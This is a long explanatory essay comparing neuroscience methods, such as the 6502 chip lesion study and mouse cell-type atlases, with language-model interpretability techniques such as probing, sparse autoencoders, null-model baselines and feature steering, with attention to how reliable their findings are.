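In language models, as in brains, being able to decode information doesn't show that the system uses it. Researchers often train a simple classifier to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. Such a classifier can be useful as a monitor even if the model doesn't use the information.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words, uses the information that classifiers can read from its activations. They trained classifiers to read several grammatical properties, including each word's part of speech and whether a phrase began or ended at that word. Then they deleted each property in turn by finding the direction in the activations that a classifier relied on, removing it, and training a new classifier on what remained, repeating these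 steps until the classifiers could do no better than guess.

Deleting part of speech made BERT much worse at predicting words, but deleting phrase boundaries made almost no difference, even though the classifiers had read them well. Across the properties tested, how easily a classifier could read a property poorly predicted how much BERT depended on it. The method removes only what a simple classifier can find, so BERT might still have used phrase boundaries in a more complicated form. Still, the team could delete a property from every activation and rerun the same sentences, which nobody can do with a mouse.

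## Testing the methods on a machine that is already understood

Elazar's team could delete information from BERT and see what changed, but nobody had an independent account of how BERT works to check the results against. Neuroscientists studying a mouse brain have the same problem, so they may never find out if one of their methods gives a wrong answer. One remedy is to test the methods on a machine that people already understand, as Jonas and Kording did with a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017).

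### A chip as a laboratory animal

The MOS 6502 and a nearly identical sister chip powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had already mapped the 6502, much as connectome researchers map a brain. They dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wiring with software and by hand. Their complete list of 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) and their connections was accurate enough to simulate the chip running its original games.

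Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten simulated seconds each, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal. They could record the state of every transistor and wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second, and change any part.

Jonas and Kording also knew how the chip works, because computer science students learn this. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores on the chip. The adding circuit consists of simpler circuits that each add one binary digit, and those consist of logic gates made from a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead a researcher towards this explanation.

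They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes to sort the transistors in one region into "types" by their connections. One type stores digital states in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly invert signals, and another controls when three registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. The analysis did find real roles, but the transistors are physically all alike, and nobody could tell from the list of types that the chip follows instructions.

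The wiring diagram did make a perfect simulation possible, because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Randi's and Shiu's teams had to make assumptions about how worm and fly neurons respond to theirs.

Next, Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against a property of what the animal sees, and call the plot a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, yet none of the five examples in the paper is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the chip's other work change from one stage of a game to the next.

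Correlations were misleading too. Among 64 transistors recorded during Space Invaders, most pairs showed little tendency to fire together, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would fire at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group patterns in real neurons, and often treat it as a clue to how the neurons interact, but the chip produces it with simple switches.

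Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within five regions of the chip, as a brain scanner averages over many cells. The averages contained rhythms resembling brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. To trace influences between the regions, they used Granger causality, a method that tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future. It correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits. But in Pitfall it missed the influence of one register, the accumulator, on the others, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

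Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors together, approximating each one's activity as a sum of a few shared patterns. This method is related to the sparse autoencoder. They chose six patterns, because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. If the chip were a brain, researchers would probably report, correctly, that its activity encodes these variables, but they still wouldn't know what the chip was calculating.

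### The Donkey Kong transistor

The lesion experiment is the best known. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on, then checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damaging any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

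Some of the last 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits that only Donkey Kong happened to need while starting up. Donkey Kong fails without these transistors and the other games don't, but calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would misdescribe what they do.

Suppose a transistor helps an adder carry a one from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. Suppose also that Donkey Kong needs that carry to add 9 and 9 as it starts, while the other two games add only numbers too small to need it. Damaging the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong. If the researchers had also tested a fourth game that adds 12 and 7, it would have failed too, and they would have seen that the transistor had no special connection to Donkey Kong.

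Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned much more from lesions if they had controlled the code, perhaps by making the chip repeat one mathematical operation. A better theory would also have helped, since someone who suspects that the chip contains adders can look for them. In their view, neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

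### The case for studying behaviour first

In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), Kording expected advances in molecular biology to move neuroscience's bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. Yves Frégnac, who had criticised the Human Brain Project in 2014, extended his criticism to the "industrialization" of neuroscience in a 2017 *Science* article, which warned that big data does not amount to knowledge. *A dynamical perspective* draws a similar lesson from the chip for biologists who measure gene activity in single cells, because their rich data have often not yielded a satisfying account of how genes regulate one another.

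*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) recommends that, in most cases, researchers analyse an animal's behaviour carefully before they look for the neurons behind it. This advice rests on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the rules it follows to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the rules. Marr thought the rules were much harder to infer from the parts than from the problem. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone, and Krakauer and colleagues add that bats fly without feathers.

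One example from Krakauer and colleagues is the mirror neuron, which fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do the same. Many scientists took this to mean that the monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that no separate behavioural experiment had shown that the monkey understood anything, so these scientists were treating an interpretation as a result.

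They also warn that an artificial task can produce brain activity that an animal never uses in ordinary life. Behavioural work can help. Young zebrafish turn their eyes inward only when they detect prey, so researchers can show a restrained fish artificial prey on a screen and tell from its eyes whether it is hunting.

The projects described so far give this argument mixed support. The International Brain Laboratory's most explanatory result, the rule by which mice average their recent choices, came from modelling behaviour. But biologists found direction-selective cells in the retina and heading cells in the rat by recording neurons, which gave theorists something to explain. So recordings, as well as behaviour, can lead to a clear idea of what a circuit computes.

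### What the chip can't settle about brains

Brains may differ from chips in ways that matter. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, while brains evolved. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and receive far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse. They allow that tuning curves may be more justified in brains, whose areas are more specialised.

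Another difference between the chip and a brain weakens the lesion result in particular. The 6502 is a general-purpose processor that runs games stored outside it, so nobody could find Donkey Kong by studying its transistors. A fly's feeding reflex depends on particular neurons, so Shiu's team could learn about feeding by silencing them. A language model is more like the chip in this respect, because the same parameters process every prompt.

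The games were also poor behaviours to study. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, and the joystick hardware was missing, so the chip did little more than start up. Few neuroscientists would choose such an uninformative task. Jonas and Kording wrote that they were checking the "naïve use" of the methods, and their results don't count against using the same methods to test a specific idea. Briggman's team, for example, recorded activity and traced wiring to test rival explanations of a known computation.

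Defenders of collecting data first can also reply that the chip supports Jain and Lichtman's case for recording every connection. Someone who learns what an adder looks like can search the existing wiring diagram for one without collecting more data. Jonas and Kording agree that the wiring diagram was a crucial first step.

Lichtman also told Knowable Magazine that the common complaint that forty years with the worm's connectome have explained little is unfair. He said that comparing worms at eight stages of development had produced many new ideas. For example, the youngest worms have a lot of feedback in their wiring, which becomes less evident as they age. The maps gave researchers something to investigate, but finding out what the feedback does takes further experiments.

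The chip is harder to reconcile with Jain and Lichtman's definition of understanding as the ability to simulate and predict. The 6502 simulator generated all the lesion results, yet a person who had only the simulator could still mistakenly believe that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

### Networks with a known answer

Interpretability researchers can inspect a language model as fully as the simulated chip, but no textbook explains how the model works. They therefore build small networks whose workings they chose. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, which converts a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Researchers can then compare a method's explanation of the network with the original program.

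Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to perform tasks through circuits specified in advance. Because they are trained, they are more realistic than compiled networks. A method that fails on them probably shouldn't be trusted on a large model. Passing is weaker evidence, because a large model may be organised in ways nobody thought to build into the test.

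Researchers can also plant features instead of circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four kinds of SAE to recover the list, giving each the correct list length and number of active entries.

In the easier version, every planted feature was equally common. Three kinds of SAE rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for about 67 percent of the variation, but recovered almost none of the features. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, which strictly limits how many entries it uses for each example, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth kind recovered 43 percent and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among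 the most common features.

An SAE can thus reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. The fourth SAE's success shows that recovering the true features is possible, and other researchers have recovered nearly all the features in simpler artificial data. But with a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that the SAE has found them.

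### Networks with nothing to find

Another kind of test applies a method to a system known to lack the mechanism in question. If the method still "finds" the mechanism, the same finding in another system is weak evidence that the mechanism is there. Statisticians call such a comparison a null model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs. They took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, which produced networks that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on both the trained and the randomized models, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had another language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. That language model then used the description to judge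 which words in other examples had been correctly marked as activating the feature. A feature scored as interpretable if these judgments were accurate.

In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the team replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared. This suggests that the random networks did well because each word enters them as the same list of numbers every time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that word, and such a feature is easy to describe.

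Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The team claims only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

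Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed every direction in the feature dictionary at a random value. In another, they fixed the patterns that determine when each entry activates. In a third, they let the directions move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. The table shows the scores they report for these baselines and for fully trained SAEs. Higher scores are better.

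| Test | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is a little strong, since the trained ones were ahead on three of the four tests. The baselines also weren't entirely random, because some part of each could still learn. But a researcher who saw 0.87 for interpretability without the comparison would probably have taken it as evidence of a meaningful dictionary. (SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different dictionaries, which is a separate problem.)

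### What a finding has to beat

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" spots in its brain because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, testing 10,000 inactive spots will produce about 500 positive results by chance.

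The paper reproduces the error with a version of BERT whose parameters are all random. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A correction like the one the salmon study needed would remove these weak correlations, but a classifier trained on the random activations could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. A classifier should therefore at least do better on the trained network than on a random one, not just better than chance.

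Interventions don't remove the problem. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations that fit equally well, even in random networks. Lesioning a part can also fail to show that it matters, because large networks often have several routes to the same output, and another part may take over. When several explanations fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them or finding a new intervention for which they predict different results.

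It also recommends choosing a null model to suit the claim. Researchers can randomise the whole network, randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a copy saved partway through training. If a claim is about what one block has learned, for instance, randomising that block is a more direct test than randomising everything. Twenty randomised versions can be enough, because the trained network's result would beat all 20 by chance at most 1 time in 21, just under the usual 5 percent threshold.

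These requirements don't apply to exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Researchers can still collect data before they have a hypothesis, as long as they don't report a suggestive pattern as a discovery.

Beating a null model is still only a minimum requirement. The Donkey Kong transistor would pass, because a randomly wired chip couldn't run any of the games, so damaging part of it couldn't stop one game and spare the others. Damaging the transistor really does stop only Donkey Kong, but it's wrong to conclude that the transistor is specific to that game. To catch that mistake, researchers have to think of another explanation, such as the transistor being part of a shared adder, and find a case where the two explanations predict different results. That case could be a fourth game for the chip, or, for a feature or circuit in a language model, a kind of text that the researchers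 didn't use to find it.

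## Cell-type atlases and feature dictionaries: two ways of listing the parts

Korznikov and colleagues knew the parts of their artificial activations because they had put them there, but researchers studying a real brain or language model have to compile a list of parts from data. Neuroscientists compile cell-type atlases, interpretability researchers compile feature dictionaries, and both have to decide how finely to divide the parts.

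### Sorting cells by their genes

One result of the BRAIN Initiative's cell census was an atlas of the whole mouse brain, described in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023). The team cut up the brains of 317 mice, region by region. They softened the tissue with an enzyme, drew it through finer and finer glass pipettes until it separated into single cells, and captured each cell separately. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, so a cell's RNA indicates which genes it is using. The team tagged each cell's RNA with a different barcode so they could sequence many cells together and still tell them apart.

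This gave them about 7 million cells, equivalent to 5 percent of the cells in one mouse brain. They discarded around 3 million, mostly because the cells were damaged or the RNA came from two cells stuck together.

Software then divided the remaining cells into groups with similar gene activity and kept dividing those groups for as long as every pair of clusters differed in at least eight genes. A gene generally counted only if it was active in at least half the cells of one cluster, at least twice as active there as in the other cluster, and used by a much smaller share of the other's cells. For example, a gene used by 90 percent of the cells in one cluster counted only if fewer than 27 percent of the cells in the other used it.

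The team found 5,322 clusters and arranged them in a hierarchy of 34 classes, 338 subclasses and 1,201 supertypes, mainly by comparing their transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off.

Breaking up the tissue destroys information about where each cell was. To recover it, Yao and colleagues cut 59 thin slices from another mouse's brain, used fluorescent probes to measure the activity of 500 genes in 4.3 million cells in place, and assigned each cell to the cluster it matched best. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, made a similar companion map, and the two teams' data largely matched on where each subclass is found.

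Cells were easier to sort in the cortex and cerebellum, which had relatively few and quite distinct types, than in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, which had many clusters that differed only slightly. Yao and colleagues warned that large neurons often break when the tissue is taken apart, so the atlas probably under-represents some of them. They also warned that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type".

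Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published a human brain atlas in the same year, with over 3,000 cell types at its finest level. They sampled more than 100 places in three adult brains and analysed over 3.3 million cells, according to *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, a conference report.

The census's successor, the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network (BICAN), is now mapping the primate brain in more detail. In November 2026 it published 26 papers on the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures involved in movement and habits. The papers cover 25.5 million cells, 21 million of them human, and identify 61 cell types shared by humans, macaques and marmosets, according to Infobae's *Crearon el mayor mapa de una región del cerebro* (2026). The target for a detailed atlas of the whole human brain is 2028, according to Portfolio's *Történelmi áttörést értek el az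 agykutatók* (2026). NIMH's *Brain Cell Atlas*, a proposal for further funding, acknowledges that the data "remains to be fully integrated".

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

An SAE takes the activation x from one place in a language model, and its encoder turns x into a longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from f. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write this as:

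f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ S(f)

Training adjusts the tables of numbers W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that feature in the activation.

Training makes the loss as small as possible. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the total squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second part, S(f), is the sparsity penalty, which in the simplest version is the sum of the entries of f. The researcher chooses λ, the weight on the penalty.

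Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: "in French" (1, 0), "about food" (−0.5, 0.87) and "a question" (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions can be in two dimensions. In this example, the encoder uses the same three directions and the offsets are zero. The table shows the results for two texts.

| Text | x | Encoder's sums | f | x̂ |
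|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (strength 4) | (4, 0) | 4, −2, −2 | 4, 0, 0 | (4, 0) |
| French (4) and about food (2) | (3, 1.7) | 3, 0, −3 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) |

The SAE rebuilds the first activation perfectly. An f of 5, 1, 1 would too, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but its penalty would be 7λ instead of 4λ. The sparsity penalty therefore favors "this is in French" over "this is very French, slightly about food and slightly a question".

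In the second text, the SAE doesn't detect the food at all. Training would adjust the encoder, but no setting of its parameters can get every combination of features right, because there are more features than dimensions. SAEs rely on only a few features being present at once.

The penalty also tends to make an SAE underestimate the strength of the features it finds. Many newer versions therefore drop it and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. After training, people or another language model read the texts that activate each feature most and name the feature.

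Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a more recent collection, covers a family of open models.

### How finely to divide

The number of clusters in the mouse atlas depends on the eight-gene rule. If Yao and colleagues had required 20 genes, many clusters would have merged, and no biological fact makes eight the right number. Another atlas of the whole mouse brain, made by a different method, has only 308 clusters, according to *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas*. The broader groups, such as subclasses, are more reliable. When Yao's team held back some cells and used the rest to classify them, it typically put 98 percent in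 the right subclass and 87 percent in the right cluster.

Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary before training it. A larger dictionary often divides one feature from a smaller dictionary into several, which researchers call feature splitting. One small SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger one had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits in base64 text, and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

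A larger dictionary can also combine features, so small dictionaries don't relate to large ones simply as subclasses relate to clusters. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn all nine combinations and need only "blue square". If blue and square are directions at right angles, each with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for the pair and about 1.4λ for the combination. The penalty therefore favours learning the combinations even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

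The same incentive causes feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Because "lion" always starts with L, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the L direction into the lion feature and leaving the L feature at zero. Someone using the L feature as a detector would then catch "lamp" and "lemon" but miss "lion". Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more training data doesn't reliably fix this.

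### Do independent runs agree?

A second team also made an atlas of the mouse brain, so the two can be checked against each other. That team sequenced cell nuclei instead of whole cells and sorted 4.4 million of them into 5,030 clusters, close to the total in the first atlas. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) compares the clusters themselves. Two clusters counted as a match only if each was the most similar to the other in the opposite atlas. There were 2,009 such pairs, or about 40 percent of the clusters in each atlas.

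The matches are probably not accidents, because in 81 percent of pairs both clusters came mainly from the same part of the brain, even though French and colleagues hadn't used location to match them. The pairs also include many of the largest clusters, so they contain half the cells in Yao's atlas and three-quarters of the nuclei in the other.

An atlas can show very clearly which broad group a cell belongs to and still be unreliable about its exact type. French and colleagues tested how well a cluster from one atlas could separate cells of its best match in another atlas from cells of the runner-up. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was about 0.6. When they compared the best match with all the other cells in the atlas, almost every cluster scored above 0.95.

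Names add to the confusion. The Allen Institute, which has made many of these atlases, says in *Annotation Comparison Explorer (ACE)* that linking cell types between its older and newer studies is a major challenge, and that scientists often write to ask how to do it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, then counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions closely matched its partner's. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, but only 30 percent in the larger Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 features.

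These percentages resemble the 40 percent for the mouse atlases, but they are more worrying because the SAEs differed only in their initial weights. The two mouse teams used different animals, laboratory methods and software, any of which could explain a mismatch.

Some features that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would activate. So a feature can be meaningful and still be missing from another dictionary. Training more SAEs reduced the share of features unique to one SAE only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

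Two later studies make the disagreement look less serious, though neither removes it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature came back. Most features returned either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average return rate was 75 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the new study used a smaller dictionary and compared only the decoder directions. The unstable features mostly responded to punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

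The unstable features also stayed within the same region of the activations from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. Similarly, two surveyors could agree on where everything in a field was even if one measured along north and east and the other along north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs and kept those that recurred most often, which produced dictionaries that were more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as before.

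Ghosh and colleagues found that part of the disagreement can come from using too little data. They compared SAEs trained on less text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set-up, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely matched only 2 percent of the reference SAE's features, and one trained on 50 million matched 29 percent, though both reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference did. They also proved that, with enough data, two such SAEs will converge on the same features if a single best dictionary exists and training finds it, but whether one exists is the point in dispute.

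### Is there a right list?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). They tested whether SAEs find such a set in GPT-2.

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If a feature duplicated something already there, adding it made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same thing twice. If the feature was new, the reconstruction usually improved. Many features improved it, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary had missed some things entirely, not just described them coarsely.

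Researchers tested whether features can be broken into smaller parts by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's parts accounted for 55 percent of the variation in the original feature directions. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

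This is good evidence against treating any one SAE's output as the list of a model's parts. It doesn't show that no such list exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one does. Some researchers think people have been looking for the parts in the wrong place, and that a model's neurons can be interpreted without a dictionary.

Some of a model's properties may have no natural division into features. In GPT-2, activations for the days of the week form a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and any two non-parallel directions in that plane can describe it, so no pair is a more natural choice of features for an SAE than any other.

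The evidence that cell types are real divisions is stronger than the evidence for dictionary features. A developing brain makes different kinds of cell through sequences of transcription factors, which gives biologists a reason to expect distinct types that doesn't depend on clustering software. Evolution provides another, since a type that humans share with marmosets is unlikely to be an artefact of one laboratory's method. These arguments are strongest for the broad groups. For the finest clusters, French and colleagues endorse the view of John Ngai, the BRAIN Initiative's director, that each is a hypothesis to test.

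### Checking the parts by other means

A biologist can test that hypothesis by measuring something other than genes, such as a cell's location. Yao's team clustered cells without using their precise positions, then found that every subclass had its own characteristic place in the brain.

Shape and electrical behaviour are harder to measure, but a method called Patch-seq captures both. An experimenter attaches a fine glass pipette to a neuron, records how it fires, fills it with dye to reveal its shape, and sucks out its contents to sequence the RNA. In 2021, Federico Scala and colleagues used it on more than 1,300 neurons in the mouse's motor cortex. Broad families of cells had clearly different shapes and firing patterns, but within a family, these traits varied gradually between types defined by their gene activity.

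Wiring is also evidence that cell types aren't arbitrary. In the MICrONS data, inhibitory cells that look different connect to different targets. But a type doesn't specify everything about a cell. The retina's direction-selective ganglion cells look alike, and Briggman's team had to record from them to find out which direction of motion each one responded to most strongly.

For features, the closest equivalent would be a measurement that wasn't used to train the SAE. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so its effect on the language model's predictions is a fairly independent check. Gerasimov's stable features pass this check as a group, because removing them damages the predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Researchers could also check whether later layers respond to a feature's direction as its name suggests, and whether a separately trained model has a similar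 feature.

A plausible name for a feature is weak evidence by comparison, since Heap and colleagues obtained descriptions that scored well even from networks with random parameters. Nobody has yet checked a large dictionary feature by feature, the way Scala's team checked neurons, although all the necessary measurements can be made without lab work.

### Reaching the cells, steering the features

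Cell-type atlases have been most valuable in giving scientists a way to reach particular cells. BICAN's atlas helps them design targeted viruses like those the BRAIN Initiative funds, because it records how each cell type regulates its genes as well as which genes are active. *Creierul uman, cartografiat la un nivel fără precedent* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that one team used the new data to make an experimental gene therapy for Parkinson's disease more precise, and that the therapy reduced tremor in animals. Nobody has tested it in patients.

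The same records help geneticists. Portfolio explains that most of the DNA variants linked to brain disorders lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, in stretches that control when genes switch on. A variant alone doesn't reveal which cells it affects, so geneticists can use the atlas to see which cells use that stretch. BICAN's scientists have connected genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder to a rare, previously unknown type of neuron that carries a particular serotonin receptor. UCLA's *From womb to world* reports that, in a related study of developing brains, schizophrenia variants overlapped especially strongly with spiny projection neurons, a major type in the basal ganglia. These are associations, and researchers still have to find out what the cells do differently in people who are ill.

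Genetic tools also can't target cells as finely as the atlas classifies them. An experimenter can usually target a family of cells, but not an individual cluster among the 5,322. French and colleagues looked for sets of four genes that would reliably separate a matched cluster from its nearest neighbours, and found them for fewer than 6 percent of matched clusters.

The obvious counterpart in a language model is steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. In 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one feature turned up so far that the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every answer. Steering compares well with a virus as an intervention because it takes effect at once, leaves no trace when switched off, and works on any prompt.

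However, researchers can be less sure what they are changing when they edit a feature. A neuron exists whether or not the atlas classifies it correctly, and an experimenter can check under a microscope whether the right cells are glowing. A feature's direction comes from the dictionary, and adding any direction, even a random one, may change what the model writes. In Korznikov's tests, partly random dictionaries worked as well as fully trained ones for targeted edits, so a successful edit is not evidence that the dictionary's features are the model's own parts.

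A feature's label may also be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the intervention but points out that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge; the name fits only the strongest activations.

Overlap also causes side effects. In the three-feature example, adding 3 units of "in French" lowers the encoder's sum for "about food" by 1.5, so a text that was mildly about food would no longer register as about food. Silencing a neuron also affects other neurons, but through synapses that researchers can trace.

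A fairer equivalent of silencing a cell type is to remove a feature while the model processes text where that feature is normally active, and see what the model gets wrong. This keeps the activations closer to ones the model would produce by itself. It also tests whether the model was using the feature, as Elazar's team tested whether BERT used grammar. The problem of overlap remains.

### Useful without being unique

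The best defence of feature dictionaries is that they can be useful without being canonical. Libraries classify books by different schemes, and a reader can find a book under any of them. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

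The experiments that seem to count most against uniqueness also provide evidence for this view. When trained on little data, Ghosh's SAEs had few closely matching features, yet they reconstructed activations and detected known concepts with a single feature about as well as the fully trained SAE. Their results were less consistent on other tasks, such as making a model forget a subject.

The defence works best when researchers use a dictionary to suggest ideas that they can check without it. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to find specific kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. The SAE's input combines a representation of each word in context with the probabilities that the models gave that word, and its features pick out candidate groups of words. Anyone can then compare the models on fresh examples from a group. If the difference persists, it doesn't matter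 whether another random seed would have produced the same group. Kenny Peng and colleagues made a similar recommendation in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

Biologists already use atlases this way. Two teams that disagree about thousands of clusters can both learn from the serotonin-receptor neuron, because their next step is to experiment on the cells.

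The defence doesn't hold for any use that depends on the list being complete. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify claims such as "a model will never lie". If a dictionary contains no feature for deception, the model may have no such feature, or another seed or a larger dictionary might have found one. Interpretability researchers have no older catalogue of features to check against. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, knew that their method was losing large neurons, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, because anatomists had described those cells long before anyone could sequence RNA.

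## Attempts to map whole language models

Researchers who map a language model have far better access to it than neuroscientists have to a brain. The table compares the animal datasets described so far with a model whose files are public.

| | Animal brains | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Complete for the worm and the fly, partial for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | All of them |
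| Strength of each connection | Mostly estimated from synapse counts | Exact |
| Activity | 75,708 good-quality neurons, pooled from 139 mice | Every activation on any prompt |
| Interventions | 23,433 pairs of neurons, tested in 113 worms | Any change to any part, on any prompt |

Copies of a model are also identical, unlike mice, whose wiring differs from one animal to the next. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing only one activation the second time, so any difference in the output comes from that change.

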